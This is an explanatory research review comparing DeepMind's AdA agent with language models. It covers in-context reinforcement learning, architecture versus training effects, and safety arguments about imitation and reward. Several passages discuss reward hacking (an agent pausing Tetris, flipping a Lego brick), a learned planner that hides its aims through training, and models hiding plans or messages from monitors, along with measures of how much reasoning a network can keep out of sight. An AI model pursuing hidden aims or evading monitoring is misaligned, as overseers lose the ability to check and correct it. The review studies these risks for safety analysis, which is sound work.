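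The goal code specifies holding a black cube. A black cube is at one end of the world and a yellow sphere is at the other, and the agent has time to reach only one of them per attempt. Holding the cube satisfies the goal but leaves the reward input at 0, while holding the sphere changes the reward input to 1 without satisfying the goal. Turner defines a reward optimiser by this choice, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

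In the first two attempts, another program controls the agent's body and picks up each object once, much as in DeepMind's demonstrations. The agent then chooses for itself in eight more attempts. The researcher repeats the test with different colours, shapes and positions, so that a habit of going left or picking up black objects can't explain the result.

Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. A goal-only check keeps the reward input at 0 for both objects to test whether the agent can follow the goal code without reward. *What is inner alignment?* discusses a similar setting, where agents have rewards during training but not testing. In a reward-only check, the goal code names an object that isn't in the world, and only the sphere brings reward. If the agent learns to pick up the sphere, it can learn from reward alone.

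| Result of the main test | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Chooses the cube, and passes both checks | It follows the stated goal over reward, at least in this setting |
| Chooses the cube, but fails the reward-only check | It may simply be unable to learn from reward here |
| Chooses the sphere | It follows reward over the stated goal, either as its aim or as evidence about the task |
| Has no stable preference | The conflict may be too unfamiliar, or the agent may be looking for a hidden rule |

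If the agent chose the sphere, the researcher would still have to find out why. In training, reward came only when the goal was met, so an agent that aimed only at the stated goal might take the reward as a sign that it had misread the code and should be holding the sphere.

The researcher could train a decoder to read from the network's vectors whether the agent represents its goal as achieved. The training data would need to come from ordinary tasks with the reward input held at 0, because otherwise the decoder might just detect the reward. If the decoder indicated that the goal was achieved while the agent held the sphere, the agent had probably reinterpreted its task. If it indicated that the goal was not achieved, and the agent kept choosing the sphere anyway, that would be much stronger evidence of reward-seeking.

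## Separating the effect of architecture from the effect of training

AdA differs from a language model in both architecture and training. If AdA turned out to follow reward over its stated goal, researchers couldn't tell from that result alone which difference was responsible. To find the effect of one, they would have to change it and hold the other fixed.

Architecture and training are hard to separate because each network needs its own settings. A standard transformer did little better than random on DMLab-30 until Parisotto and colleagues moved its normalisation. Before that change, researchers might have concluded that transformers can't learn from reward. It is also unclear what researchers should match when comparing networks, since two networks with the same number of weights may need different amounts of computation and retain different lengths of history.

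### The same training with different networks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compared three kinds of memory for its agent, AdA, while keeping the total number of weights the same. The agent with a Transformer-XL did best, and the agent with a plain GRU failed to adapt. Adding an attention step to the GRU made up most of the difference between the two.

The GRU with attention stored 64 past activations, one from every eighth step, covering 512 steps. At each step it used its current hidden state as a query and fed what it retrieved back into the GRU. A plain GRU has only its hidden state. If each update preserved 99% of some piece of information, only 5% would remain after 300 steps, the length of AdA's longest attempts. The plain GRU's main limitation seems to be that it lacks direct access to older activations.

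The developers conclude that recurrent networks can't adapt in XLand, but their evidence is a single training run with one kind of recurrent network. Elsewhere, recurrent networks trained with reinforcement learning do adapt. RL² improved in bandits and mazes using a GRU, and it used an LSTM to learn to find the hidden platform in Watermaze from camera images.

Laskin and colleagues compared a transformer with an LSTM under two kinds of training. For algorithm distillation, the LSTM read the recorded history up to the previous step, and a small network combined its output with the current observation to predict the next action. The researchers tuned the size of each part. In Dark Key-to-Door the LSTM learned in context, but the transformer consistently did better.

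For RL², the researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM on reward in Dark Room and kept the best settings for each. The two reached similar final scores, but the transformer's returns were less steady, so they used an LSTM for RL² in their other navigation tests.

| | Imitating learners, in Dark Key-to-Door | Reward, in Dark Room |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Adapts, and does better | Adapts, but less steadily |
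| LSTM | Adapts, but less well | Adapts, with a similar final score |

All four combinations of architecture and training adapted in context. The transformer had an advantage only under imitation, perhaps because training on a fixed set of recordings avoids the instability of training on reward. But the two comparisons used different tasks, which may also explain some of the difference.

Structured state-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network. In each layer, the hidden state x follows a linear rule,

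xₙ = Axₙ₋₁ + Buₙ

where uₙ is the new input and A and B are matrices. Two steps combine into one rule of the same form, xₙ = A²xₙ₋₂ + ABuₙ₋₁ + Buₙ. A computer can therefore process separate stretches of a sequence in parallel and join the results, whereas an LSTM has to go through the steps one at a time.

Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the state space model S5 by adding a flag that clears its memory at the right moments in training. In one test, agents had to balance a pole on a cart without observing any speeds. Random matrices scrambled each agent's observations and actions differently in each lifetime, so it had to relearn the controls every time. The agents trained on lifetimes of 16 attempts, and the test lifetimes had 32. S5 did better than a GRU and kept improving past the 16th attempt, while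 the GRU seemed to have overfitted to the training length.

Lu and colleagues also trained S5 and an LSTM on six simulated control tasks, again with scrambled inputs and outputs, using Muesli, the algorithm used to train AdA. S5 learned faster and earned more reward than the LSTM. On five tasks outside its training, S5 did well on some but failed completely at swinging up a pendulum. They left out transformers, which ran too slowly on long histories, so the results don't show whether S5 adapts better or worse than a transformer.

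Architecture evidently affects how steadily an agent trains, how well it adapts and how many attempts it keeps improving for. But after training, GRUs, LSTMs, state-space models and transformers have all earned more reward with experience while their weights stayed fixed. None of these comparisons tested whether an agent aims at reward itself.

### The same kind of network with different training

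The cleanest comparison that varies the training data and keeps the architecture fixed is the earlier one between AD and expert distillation. Only the recordings differed, and only AD reliably improved by trial and error. Gato had the further disadvantage that, according to Laskin and colleagues, its training sequences contained no rewards, so it could not learn how to respond to them.

Different objectives can also lead to the same computation. Xie and colleagues distinguish between training a network to copy a known learning algorithm and training it on good actions or accurate values, which requires the network to develop its own learning rule. Liang and Lai trained a linear attention layer to copy SARSA, and the learned weights compute TD errors as attention scores. The weights in Xie and colleagues' chain-of-thought design also compute TD errors this way, but they minimise a training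 loss that doesn't involve copying an algorithm. Finding this computation in a network therefore wouldn't show how the network was trained.

Language models make it possible to compare text prediction with reward training that follows it, using the same network.

### How language models explore before further training

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in a prompt. Their developers had already fine-tuned these chat models after pretraining, but the researchers did not train them further. In the main problem, one of five buttons gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others did so with probability 0.4.

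In more than 60% of its 500-round games with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times and then never returned to it. A greedy player, who tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average, makes a similar mistake. The best button pays nothing on its first try 40% of the time, and in 87% of those cases at least one other button pays on its first try. That other button's average stays above zero, so the player never returns to the best button, whose average is zero. A greedy player therefore abandons the best button after one try in at least 35% of games.

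Only one of the configurations explored well. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, room for written reasoning, and a summary of each button's average reward and how often it had been pressed. This configuration earned rewards comparable to Thompson sampling's. Software outside the model prepared the summary, and GPT-4 failed without it. These models are from 2023, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

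In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of greedy behavior in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They gave the models a bandit task with ten arms and 50 pulls. With written reasoning, the version with two billion weights tried 40% of the arms on average, and the versions with nine and 27 billion tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

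The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action was most common in its context, even when that action gave low rewards. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this comes from supervised pretraining, since agents trained by imitation have shown a similar bias. The largest model mostly avoided this bias but was still greedy.

The largest model often chose greedily even after it had worked out a better choice. The researchers asked it to calculate UCB's score for each arm and act on the result. It identified the right arm 87% of the time, but in those cases it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. When software made it try every arm first, it did nearly as well as UCB, so its weakness was in gathering information rather than using it.

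There is also evidence that language models can improve from reward without further training. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) presents them as in-context reinforcement learners, and Xie and colleagues describe work in which numerical rewards, given over repeated rounds of prompting, consistently improved performance on control tasks. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* disputes that this is reinforcement learning, because it found the process closer to learning from examples.

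### How reinforcement learning changes their exploration

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma models to maximize reward. The training signal for each choice included the reward from later pulls, so training could reinforce exploration that led to more reward later. The smallest model went from trying 40% of the arms to about 50%, which was still too little, and its regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, fell. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 for choosing an untried arm, the model tried 70%.

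Training the model to imitate recordings of UCB worked better than training it on reward, and its regret was comparable to UCB's own. As with RL² and the 50 slot machines, the network could represent a good strategy that training on reward hadn't found.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed which rewards count. They started with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. Standard reinforcement learning treated every attempt separately. Their own method, LaMer, gave the model up to three attempts in a row and trained it on

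G = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂

where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the returns from the three attempts and γ was normally 0.6. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, which stayed in its context for the next one. Both methods used the same number of attempts per weight update, though LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts had to run in sequence.

The researchers tested the models on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper, and a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

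| | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.8, then 12.9 | 41.6, then 44.1 | 42.4, then 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 4.5, then 8.6 | 52.0, then 55.1 | 44.1, then 74.4 |
| Online shop | 1.4, then 2.3 | 73.4, then 75.2 | 67.8, then 89.1 |

Standard training greatly improved the first attempt, but further attempts added little. In two of the three tests, LaMer did worse than standard training on the first attempt but overtook it on later ones. This is the expected result if a model gives up some early success to gather information, which AdA apparently didn't do.

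Jiang and colleagues also measured how much a model's attempts at the same task varied. The attempts varied most before training and least after standard reinforcement learning, with LaMer in between. Variety alone isn't enough for success, because the untrained model rarely succeeded.

LaMer also did better on two kinds of household task that neither method used in training. It succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for standard training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%.

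The comparison with standard training changes two things at once, because LaMer counts later rewards and also trains with earlier attempts in its context. The researchers also varied γ alone, which is a cleaner test of the objective. A value of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and the shop, while Minesweeper benefited from 0.9. In the earlier two-armed example, with three attempts, exploring loses 0.2 at first, and the later gains would be worth 0.14 with a γ of 0.6 or 0.26 with a γ of 0.9. The best γ therefore depends partly on how much reward an agent must give up to get information.

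Text pretraining also leaves biases that a network trained from scratch doesn't have. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested language models on bandits whose arms have meaningful names. The models explored less when the names suggested which arms were good, which helped when the names matched the rewards and severely hurt performance when they didn't. AdA receives a black cube as an image and a few code numbers, with no associations from text. A difference in exploration between AdA and a language model could therefore come from the wording of the task as well as from the training objective.

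### How far AdA and a language model share an architecture

AdA and a typical language model have the same core of attention steps and feed-forward networks, but much of what surrounds it is different.

| | AdA | Typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input at each position | An image, the goal, the last action and reward, and other information in one vector | One token |
| Output | An LSTM predicts actions, values and rewards | Probabilities for the next token |
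| Possible actions | Movements and handling of objects | Tens of thousands of tokens or more |
| Computation before acting | One pass through the network | One pass for every token it writes first |
| Size | 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the transformer | Usually billions of weights |
| Training data | Its own experience in XLand | Text, often followed by training on reward |

Gating distinguishes AdA from language models less than it may seem. AdA's gates are inside its feed-forward networks and follow a design that Noam Shazeer published in 2020 for language models. Llama also has gates of this kind. Parisotto and colleagues' gates serve a different purpose.

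The LSTM matters more because AdA's actions don't come straight from a transformer, as a language model's tokens do, although its long-term memory is still in the transformer. More than half of AdA's weights are outside the transformer. In the smallest version trained, 35 million of the 41 million weights were outside it.

Written reasoning may be the most important difference in behaviour between language models and AdA. *Reward Is Enough* treats each token as an action and all the text so far as the state, so a language model can take hundreds of actions that change only its own context before it does anything in the world. AdA can't write notes to itself before it acts. Schmied and colleagues found that written reasoning has a large effect within a single network. Without it, the small Gemma model trained on reward barely matched the same model that reasoned in writing but had no reward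 training.

AdA and language models share an architecture in the sense that both have an attention-based core. AdA shows that such a core, with suitable parts around it, can learn from reward and adapt by trial and error. It doesn't show how a much larger network pretrained on text would behave after the same training.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no study that varies architecture, objective and data together. One could begin with a single transformer and the tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, with every observation, action and reward written as tokens so that the network never has to change. Half of the copies would start from random weights and half from weights trained on text. Each copy would then get one of five kinds of further training:

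- none
- predicting the actions of experts
- predicting the actions in learning histories
- reward from the current attempt only
- reward over a whole lifetime

This makes ten conditions. Repeating them with a state-space model would make 20, and training each with five random seeds would take 100 runs, so the networks would probably have to be small.

An agent that trains on reward collects its own data, so changing its objective also changes its data. To separate the two effects, the researchers could record all of the reward-trained agents' experience and train new copies on it, some to predict actions and others to estimate values. Those copies would differ only in their objective. Tarasov and colleagues made this kind of comparison between Algorithm Distillation (AD) and training on value targets.

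Action names should be meaningless, so that associations learned from text can't help or mislead a network. Both kinds of network should have the same opportunity to write out their reasoning, and each needs its own tuning. The researchers should report results for equal computation as well as for equal numbers of training steps, because the best model size for AdA depended on which of these was matched.

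Suppose the final scores in four of the conditions were as follows.

| | Text only | Text, then lifetime reward |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 | 70 |
| State-space model | 15 | 50 |

If a transformer scored 5 points higher than a state-space model after training on text alone, and reward training then added 50 points to the transformer's score and 35 to the state-space model's, the transformer's lead would grow to 20 points. Training would have a larger effect than architecture, but the transformer would benefit from it more. Comparing only the text-trained transformer with the reward-trained state-space model, much as people compare language models with classic game-playing agents, would show a 30-point difference without showing how much of it came from architecture and how much from training.

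Agents can earn the same reward in different ways, so comparing scores isn't enough. A more informative measurement is whether an agent gives up reward for information when doing so is worthwhile. In the two-armed example, an agent that weighs future gains should try the uncertain arm first if it has six attempts and avoid it if it has only one. An agent that explores out of habit or by chance would try it about equally often in both cases. The test in which the stated goal conflicts with the reward would then show which one each agent follows.

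Researchers could also look inside the networks. Fang and Rajan found that as their transformer's context grew, its vectors for different places came to resemble the layout of the grid. They note that others have found similar structure in language models. If such maps appeared after every kind of training, including training on text alone, they would not be a sign of reward training.

If architecture mattered most, the transformers would behave alike whatever their training, and differently from the state-space models. Copies with the same training would behave alike in both architectures if training mattered most. The most relevant comparison for language models is between copies trained on lifetime reward from random weights and copies trained on text first. The researchers should compare them when they reach the same score, since text may give one group a head start. If the two groups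 still differed in how they explored, or in whether they chose the stated goal or the reward, learning from text would have had an effect that reward training didn't erase. Repeating the tests as training continued would show whether that effect fades.

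## Which safety claims about language models survive

AdA is a counterexample to the claim that no transformer can be a goal-pursuing agent. It relies on attention for its memory, reaches the same outcome in different ways and recovers from its mistakes.

AdA's actions come out of an LSTM, so it arguably isn't a pure transformer, but AMAGO, which has only small networks on top of its transformer, also learned to carry out sequences of instructions. The counterexample concerns only flexible goal pursuit. Nobody has shown that AdA searches over plans internally or aims at reward for its own sake, so it doesn't refute the claim that transformers can't do those things.

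AdA also doesn't show that language models pursue goals, only that a transformer trained with reinforcement learning can. It doesn't show that architecture never matters, either. If reward training turned 99% of recurrent networks but only 50% of transformers into goal-pursuing agents, AdA could still exist, and the choice of network would matter a great deal.

One can test whether a safety claim depends on the network or the training by changing one of them and checking whether the reasoning still holds. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) write that language models based on pretrained transformers "do not possess directly trained agency" because prediction is the only training objective. An LSTM trained on the same text would also lack this kind of agency, while a transformer trained on reward, such as AdA, could have it. The claim is therefore about training, and AdA doesn't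 contradict it.

Bereska and Gavves add that a model trained only to predict can still produce characters that behave like agents, and that reinforcement learning can turn such a model into an agent. They exclude GPT-4 from their description because OpenAI had already fine-tuned it. Developers now fine-tune nearly all the language models that people use, so that description covers few of them.

### Decency learned from people

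Byrnes's argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* also depends on training. Random actions almost never achieve anything difficult, so a capable AI must have some way of finding actions that work. He thinks there are only two ways in practice. An AI can have goals and search for actions that achieve them, which he calls consequentialism, or it can imitate people who already know what to do.

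*Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, explains why he expects language models and agents trained on reward to differ in character. When the next letter in the training text is "a", a language model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, so its observations directly become its behaviour. An agent trained on reward can learn from people's behaviour without copying it. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. In the same way, it could learn all about kindness without becoming kind. Kindness in human text is usually sincere, so Byrnes thinks a model that imitates the text will usually be sincere too.

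Byrnes argues that agents trained on reward are ruthless by default, and cites cases where they exploited loopholes, such as a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. These cases show that such agents find unintended ways to score, but not how a much more capable agent would treat people. Byrnes relies on the theoretical argument for that.

Byrnes expects the most dangerous future AI to be a model-based actor-critic agent, with a safety profile closer to MuZero's than to a language model's. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered board games and Atari by learning a model of each game from its own play. AdA uses a transformer, but by this taxonomy it belongs with MuZero because it has a policy, value estimates and a learned model, and its developers used no human data. Unlike MuZero, AdA doesn't use its learned model to search for its next action, but the taxonomy is based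 on the source of an agent's competence, which for AdA is reward.

AdA isn't evidence of ruthlessness, because XLand contains nobody to deceive or harm, and in the two-player tasks both players have the same goal. In those tasks, an agent that cared about its partner could behave the same way as one that didn't.

Byrnes thinks language models won't both reach superintelligence and remain decent. If they continue to rely on imitation, he expects that they will never reach superintelligence and that someone will build it another way. If developers instead modify them to rely on consequentialism, he expects them to lose their decency.

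Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, in the hope that they develop new sciences. He argues that something would have to choose which new ideas to keep, based on whether they worked, and that this selection would gradually replace the original human text as an influence on the models. One commenter replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, and that the models could judge new ideas by the values they already had, as people do. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to settle the disagreement.

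Byrnes also doubts that imitation can teach a model how to learn. He predicts that a language model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory but not how to invent a new field. Algorithm distillation is a partial counterexample, because its transformer was trained to predict learners and did learn to improve. But it improved only on new tasks of a familiar kind, which is much less than Byrnes has in mind.

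### How much ability comes from imitation?

Byrnes's reassurance about current models depends on them getting nearly all their ability from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* he puts the share at 99%, and illustrates it with partly made-up probabilities that a model will write a correct proof of a hard theorem.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After predicting text | 0.1% |
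| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training on answers a program can check | 30% |

The model's success rate doubles about 164 times between the first row and the last, and text prediction accounts for 156 of those doublings, or 95%. The later training accounts for the rest, but it still raises the success rate from one in 1,000 attempts to nearly one in three.

For safety, the smaller contribution may matter as much. Training that makes a behaviour 300 times more common can do the same for dishonest methods if they earn reward. A model could therefore get most of its ability from human text and still behave quite differently from the people who wrote it. Byrnes accepts much of this. He suspects that training on checkable answers has already made models more willing to lie and cheat. However, his evidence is partly reports from heavy users, and he notes that some early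 training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating.

There is better evidence that reward mostly brings out abilities a model already has. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a review of research on training with checkable answers, describes a comparison of language models before and after this training. The trained models were right more often on each attempt, but with about 1,000 attempts per problem, the original models solved more of the problems at least once. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000, so a model can have an ability even if it nearly always fails.

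Reward is also an inefficient way to learn something new. A language model can learn from every token of a text, whereas a pass or fail at the end of a long solution gives it at most one bit of information. A reader of Byrnes's July 2026 essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, singles out this argument.

But by 2026, models with both kinds of training were solving problems that no person had solved. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) lists several later results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and in August OpenAI published ten more results.

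These results refute a crude version of Byrnes's premise, that a language model outputs only what a person would have written in the same situation, but Byrnes's own version allows for generalisation. For example, a model might solve an open problem by combining methods from its training text, after reward has taught it when to use each one.

It is hard to tell whether reward training creates the ability to prove a theorem or makes existing skills more reliable, because small improvements at each step compound over a long proof. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and the model before reward training gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would probably produce no complete proof. If reward training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. A fairer test would give the same open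 problems to the model before and after reward training, with a proof checker and as many attempts as practical.

Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift in training from ever more text prediction to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called training on checkable rewards a major new stage in which models develop strategies that look like reasoning. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that his 99% figure might stop being true if this stage grew enough, and that people should then worry more about deception. A safety argument that relies on this figure therefore needs a new estimate for each generation of models.

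### The case that imitating people is safe

Cohen and Hutter defend imitation with a simpler argument. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very bad imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be more accurate than that.

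Critics reply that training a network to predict people doesn't determine how it makes its predictions. It might recall similar text, simulate a person's thinking, or contain a planner with its own aims that predicts accurately only while doing so serves those aims. All of these could score equally well in training. On this view, safety depends on what the network has learned to compute, and its architecture and training matter only because they make some computations more likely than others.

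The critics are right that a training objective does not determine the method a model learns. Fang and Rajan, for example, found that transformers trained on the same objective learned different methods on grids and tree mazes. But Cohen and Hutter claim only that extinction is unlikely. To rebut that claim, the critics need a reason to expect that training on human behaviour would produce a dangerous planner.

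One suggested reason is that predicting people requires simulating their plans. For example, to predict the keystrokes of someone about to arrange a purchase of computers, a network may have to work out which emails would lead to the purchase. But Cohen and Hutter point out that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Unless something sends the emails, the plan is only an intermediate step in a prediction.

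Another suggestion, from Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimisers, is that a planner inside the network might predict people accurately throughout training, so that training would leave it alone, and then pursue its own aims. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would need to know that it was running on a computer on Earth and that its outputs affected later changes to its weights. The prediction task doesn't require this knowledge. The planner would also contribute nothing to accuracy, because another part of the network would make the predictions and the planner would merely approve them. Training should therefore put the planner's weights to better use. Cohen and Hutter admit that this last argument isn't conclusive.

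The case also assumes that the system will imitate people well even in situations unlike its training data. Byrnes gives examples where language models have not, such as the threats that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users. Whom the system imitates also matters, since a transformer trained to predict reward-seeking agents can behave like one. The case doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter note that an agent trained on reward might understand what people want very well but would still choose its actions to maximise reward. AdA is therefore outside their argument, and a language model with a lot of reward training is at least partly outside it.

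### Goals and plans in plain language

Other safety claims rest on how developers build a system around a language model. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) discusses agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. Software repeatedly gives the relevant sentences to a language model, prompts it for the next action, and adds the results to the file. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent set out to run in a local election and spent the day persuading its neighbours to vote for it.

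They argue that this design avoids two common failures. The first is a badly specified reward. Researchers once rewarded an agent for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but the agent flipped the brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction in English, and a good language model can distinguish flipping the brick from stacking it. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent trained to open chests with scarce keys ends up collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent can infer from its instructions that keys are useful only for opening chests. People can also read its plans and stop it if necessary.

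Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use an existing estimate of about 10% for the chance that advanced AI, if developed, leads to a catastrophe through loss of control. It is the product of four probabilities:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

They think language agents greatly reduce the first and third, and moderately reduce the second. If "greatly" means by a factor of ten and "moderately" means by half, the result is 0.05%. If they mean by 50% and by about 25%, the result is 1.9%. The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the reductions, and the calculation isn't evidence for any particular size.

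They use "architecture" to mean the whole system rather than the network. Gato is itself a transformer, but they use it as an example of a system without these advantages because it has no goals or plans that people can read. They think the future would be much less safe if advanced descendants of Gato acted directly on the physical world. AdA is even less like a language agent, since it receives its goal as six numbers and keeps its memories as vectors.

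One worry is that the language model might have aims of its own and hide them in the plans it writes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this unlikely because nobody tells the model that it is controlling an agent, and any long-term scheme would have to go through a file that people can read. When they posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that fine-tuning scores a model on longer tasks and so, in effect, teaches it what it is for. Kirk-Giannini replied that the model would still have to recognise prompts that came from an agent, form a plan, and store the plan where it could find it again but observers couldn't.

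The commenter then predicted that developers would train models to act as agents and tell the models that they were agents. Kirk-Giannini answered that this would be a different kind of system, and that the paper claimed only that some ways of building language agents are safer. That answer defends the argument but narrows its scope. LaMer, for instance, trains a language model as an agent using reward. People can still read the model's written reflections, but the model is no longer an uninvolved component that has no information about the task.

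### How much reasoning a network can hide

A network's architecture matters most directly for whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through something a human can read.

To calculate the depth, they break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and find the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a computer can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Adding about 1,000 numbers takes ten rounds. A network can therefore become much wider with little increase in depth, whereas each extra layer adds its own full sequence of operations to the depth.

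The published figures are upper bounds, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same result and finding the shortest is usually impractical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the figures by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting each written token as readable.

| Model | Maximum opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
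| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's figure. The researchers also wrote a program that computes looser bounds more quickly. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, so its use of experts may not explain the whole difference.

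Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer. They count operations slightly differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those above:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors and S is the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. If the same model reasoned by feeding vectors instead of words back into itself, 1,000 steps would give a depth of over five million.

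No open-source model that reasons in writing exceeds 17,000 on this measure. Developers have mostly made models reason longer by having them write more text, which people can read. But this could change without anyone abandoning the transformer. Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Some reports suggest that Astra runs its layers more than once for each token. OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but they don't know whether this is why it is harder to monitor.

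A model with a low figure has to write something down during long reasoning, but what it writes may not be clear or honest. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as readable even if reward training later garbles it, so that developers can calculate the measure before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer could in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

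Low depth also doesn't prevent a model from pursuing goals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that a shallow network would struggle to do much planning before a single output. AdA chooses each action after one pass through a six-layer transformer, yet it pursues a goal for minutes at a time. It can do so because it sees the result of each action before it chooses the next.

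### Depth in an agent like AdA

A rough count illustrates how the measure depends on training as well as architecture. Suppose an agent has a six-layer transformer and acts for 1,500 steps, which is five attempts of the maximum length in XLand. The count uses whole layers instead of simple operations, and it leaves out the parts of AdA that process images and turn the transformer's output into actions.

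The transformer's memory doesn't lengthen the chain. When a layer attends to an earlier step, it uses what a lower layer produced there, so information moves up one layer each time and reaches the top after six. It can return to the bottom only through the action, which the agent receives as an input at the next step. If the action counts as readable, the chain ends there and the depth is six layers. Otherwise, the chain continues through all 1,500 steps and the depth is 9,000 layers.

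An LSTM or GRU also passes its hidden state directly from one step to the next. So even if its actions are readable, a chain of computation can run through all 1,500 steps without passing through an action.

| | Actions readable | Actions not readable |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer transformer | 6 | 9,000 |
| Six-layer LSTM or GRU | About 1,500 | 9,000 |

The depth is low only for a transformer with readable outputs, so the safety benefit seems to require both the transformer architecture and training on human language. A language model's tokens are readable because it learned them from human text. Sheffield and colleagues count an output as readable only if the model started from training on material that people can understand. AdA's actions don't meet that standard. Someone watching could see AdA turn left but couldn't tell why from the action. Sheffield and colleagues also count invented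 tokens as unreadable when language models reason in them, even though these models are transformers and produce the tokens one at a time.

They also consider an alternative rule that counts any sufficiently small output as a break in the chain, whatever the output means. Under this rule, AdA's depth would be six. The rule makes some sense, because an agent that chooses among 1,000 actions passes on at most ten bits at each step. The 9,000 layers are therefore an upper limit on the length of a chain, not an estimate of how much hidden reasoning AdA does. Sheffield and colleagues advise developers to apply the measure only to general-purpose models, which AdA is not.

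The division between transformers and recurrent networks isn't absolute either. Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba, a recurrent language model of the state-space type, as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, because a computer can combine many of its steps at once.

### Learning without human data

These distinctions matter more because some developers want to make powerful AI less dependent on learning from human text. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced in April that it was investing in Ineffable Intelligence, a company led by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero and formerly headed reinforcement learning at DeepMind. The company wants to build systems that go beyond human-generated data and discover knowledge from their own experience. The fund is also giving it access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers.

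The announcement describes an ambition, not a finished system, and it doesn't specify a network or completely rule out human data. If the company did train an agent entirely on its own experience, the agent would have no human decency to imitate, and Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't apply to it. Using a transformer wouldn't make the agent's reasoning readable. Its developers could have it store its goals and plans as sentences, but they would first have to teach it a human language.

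Byrnes has criticised a proposal by Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton for AI that learns mainly from experience. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent care about people. AdA's developers didn't have to solve that problem, because a program could check whether AdA was holding a black cube.
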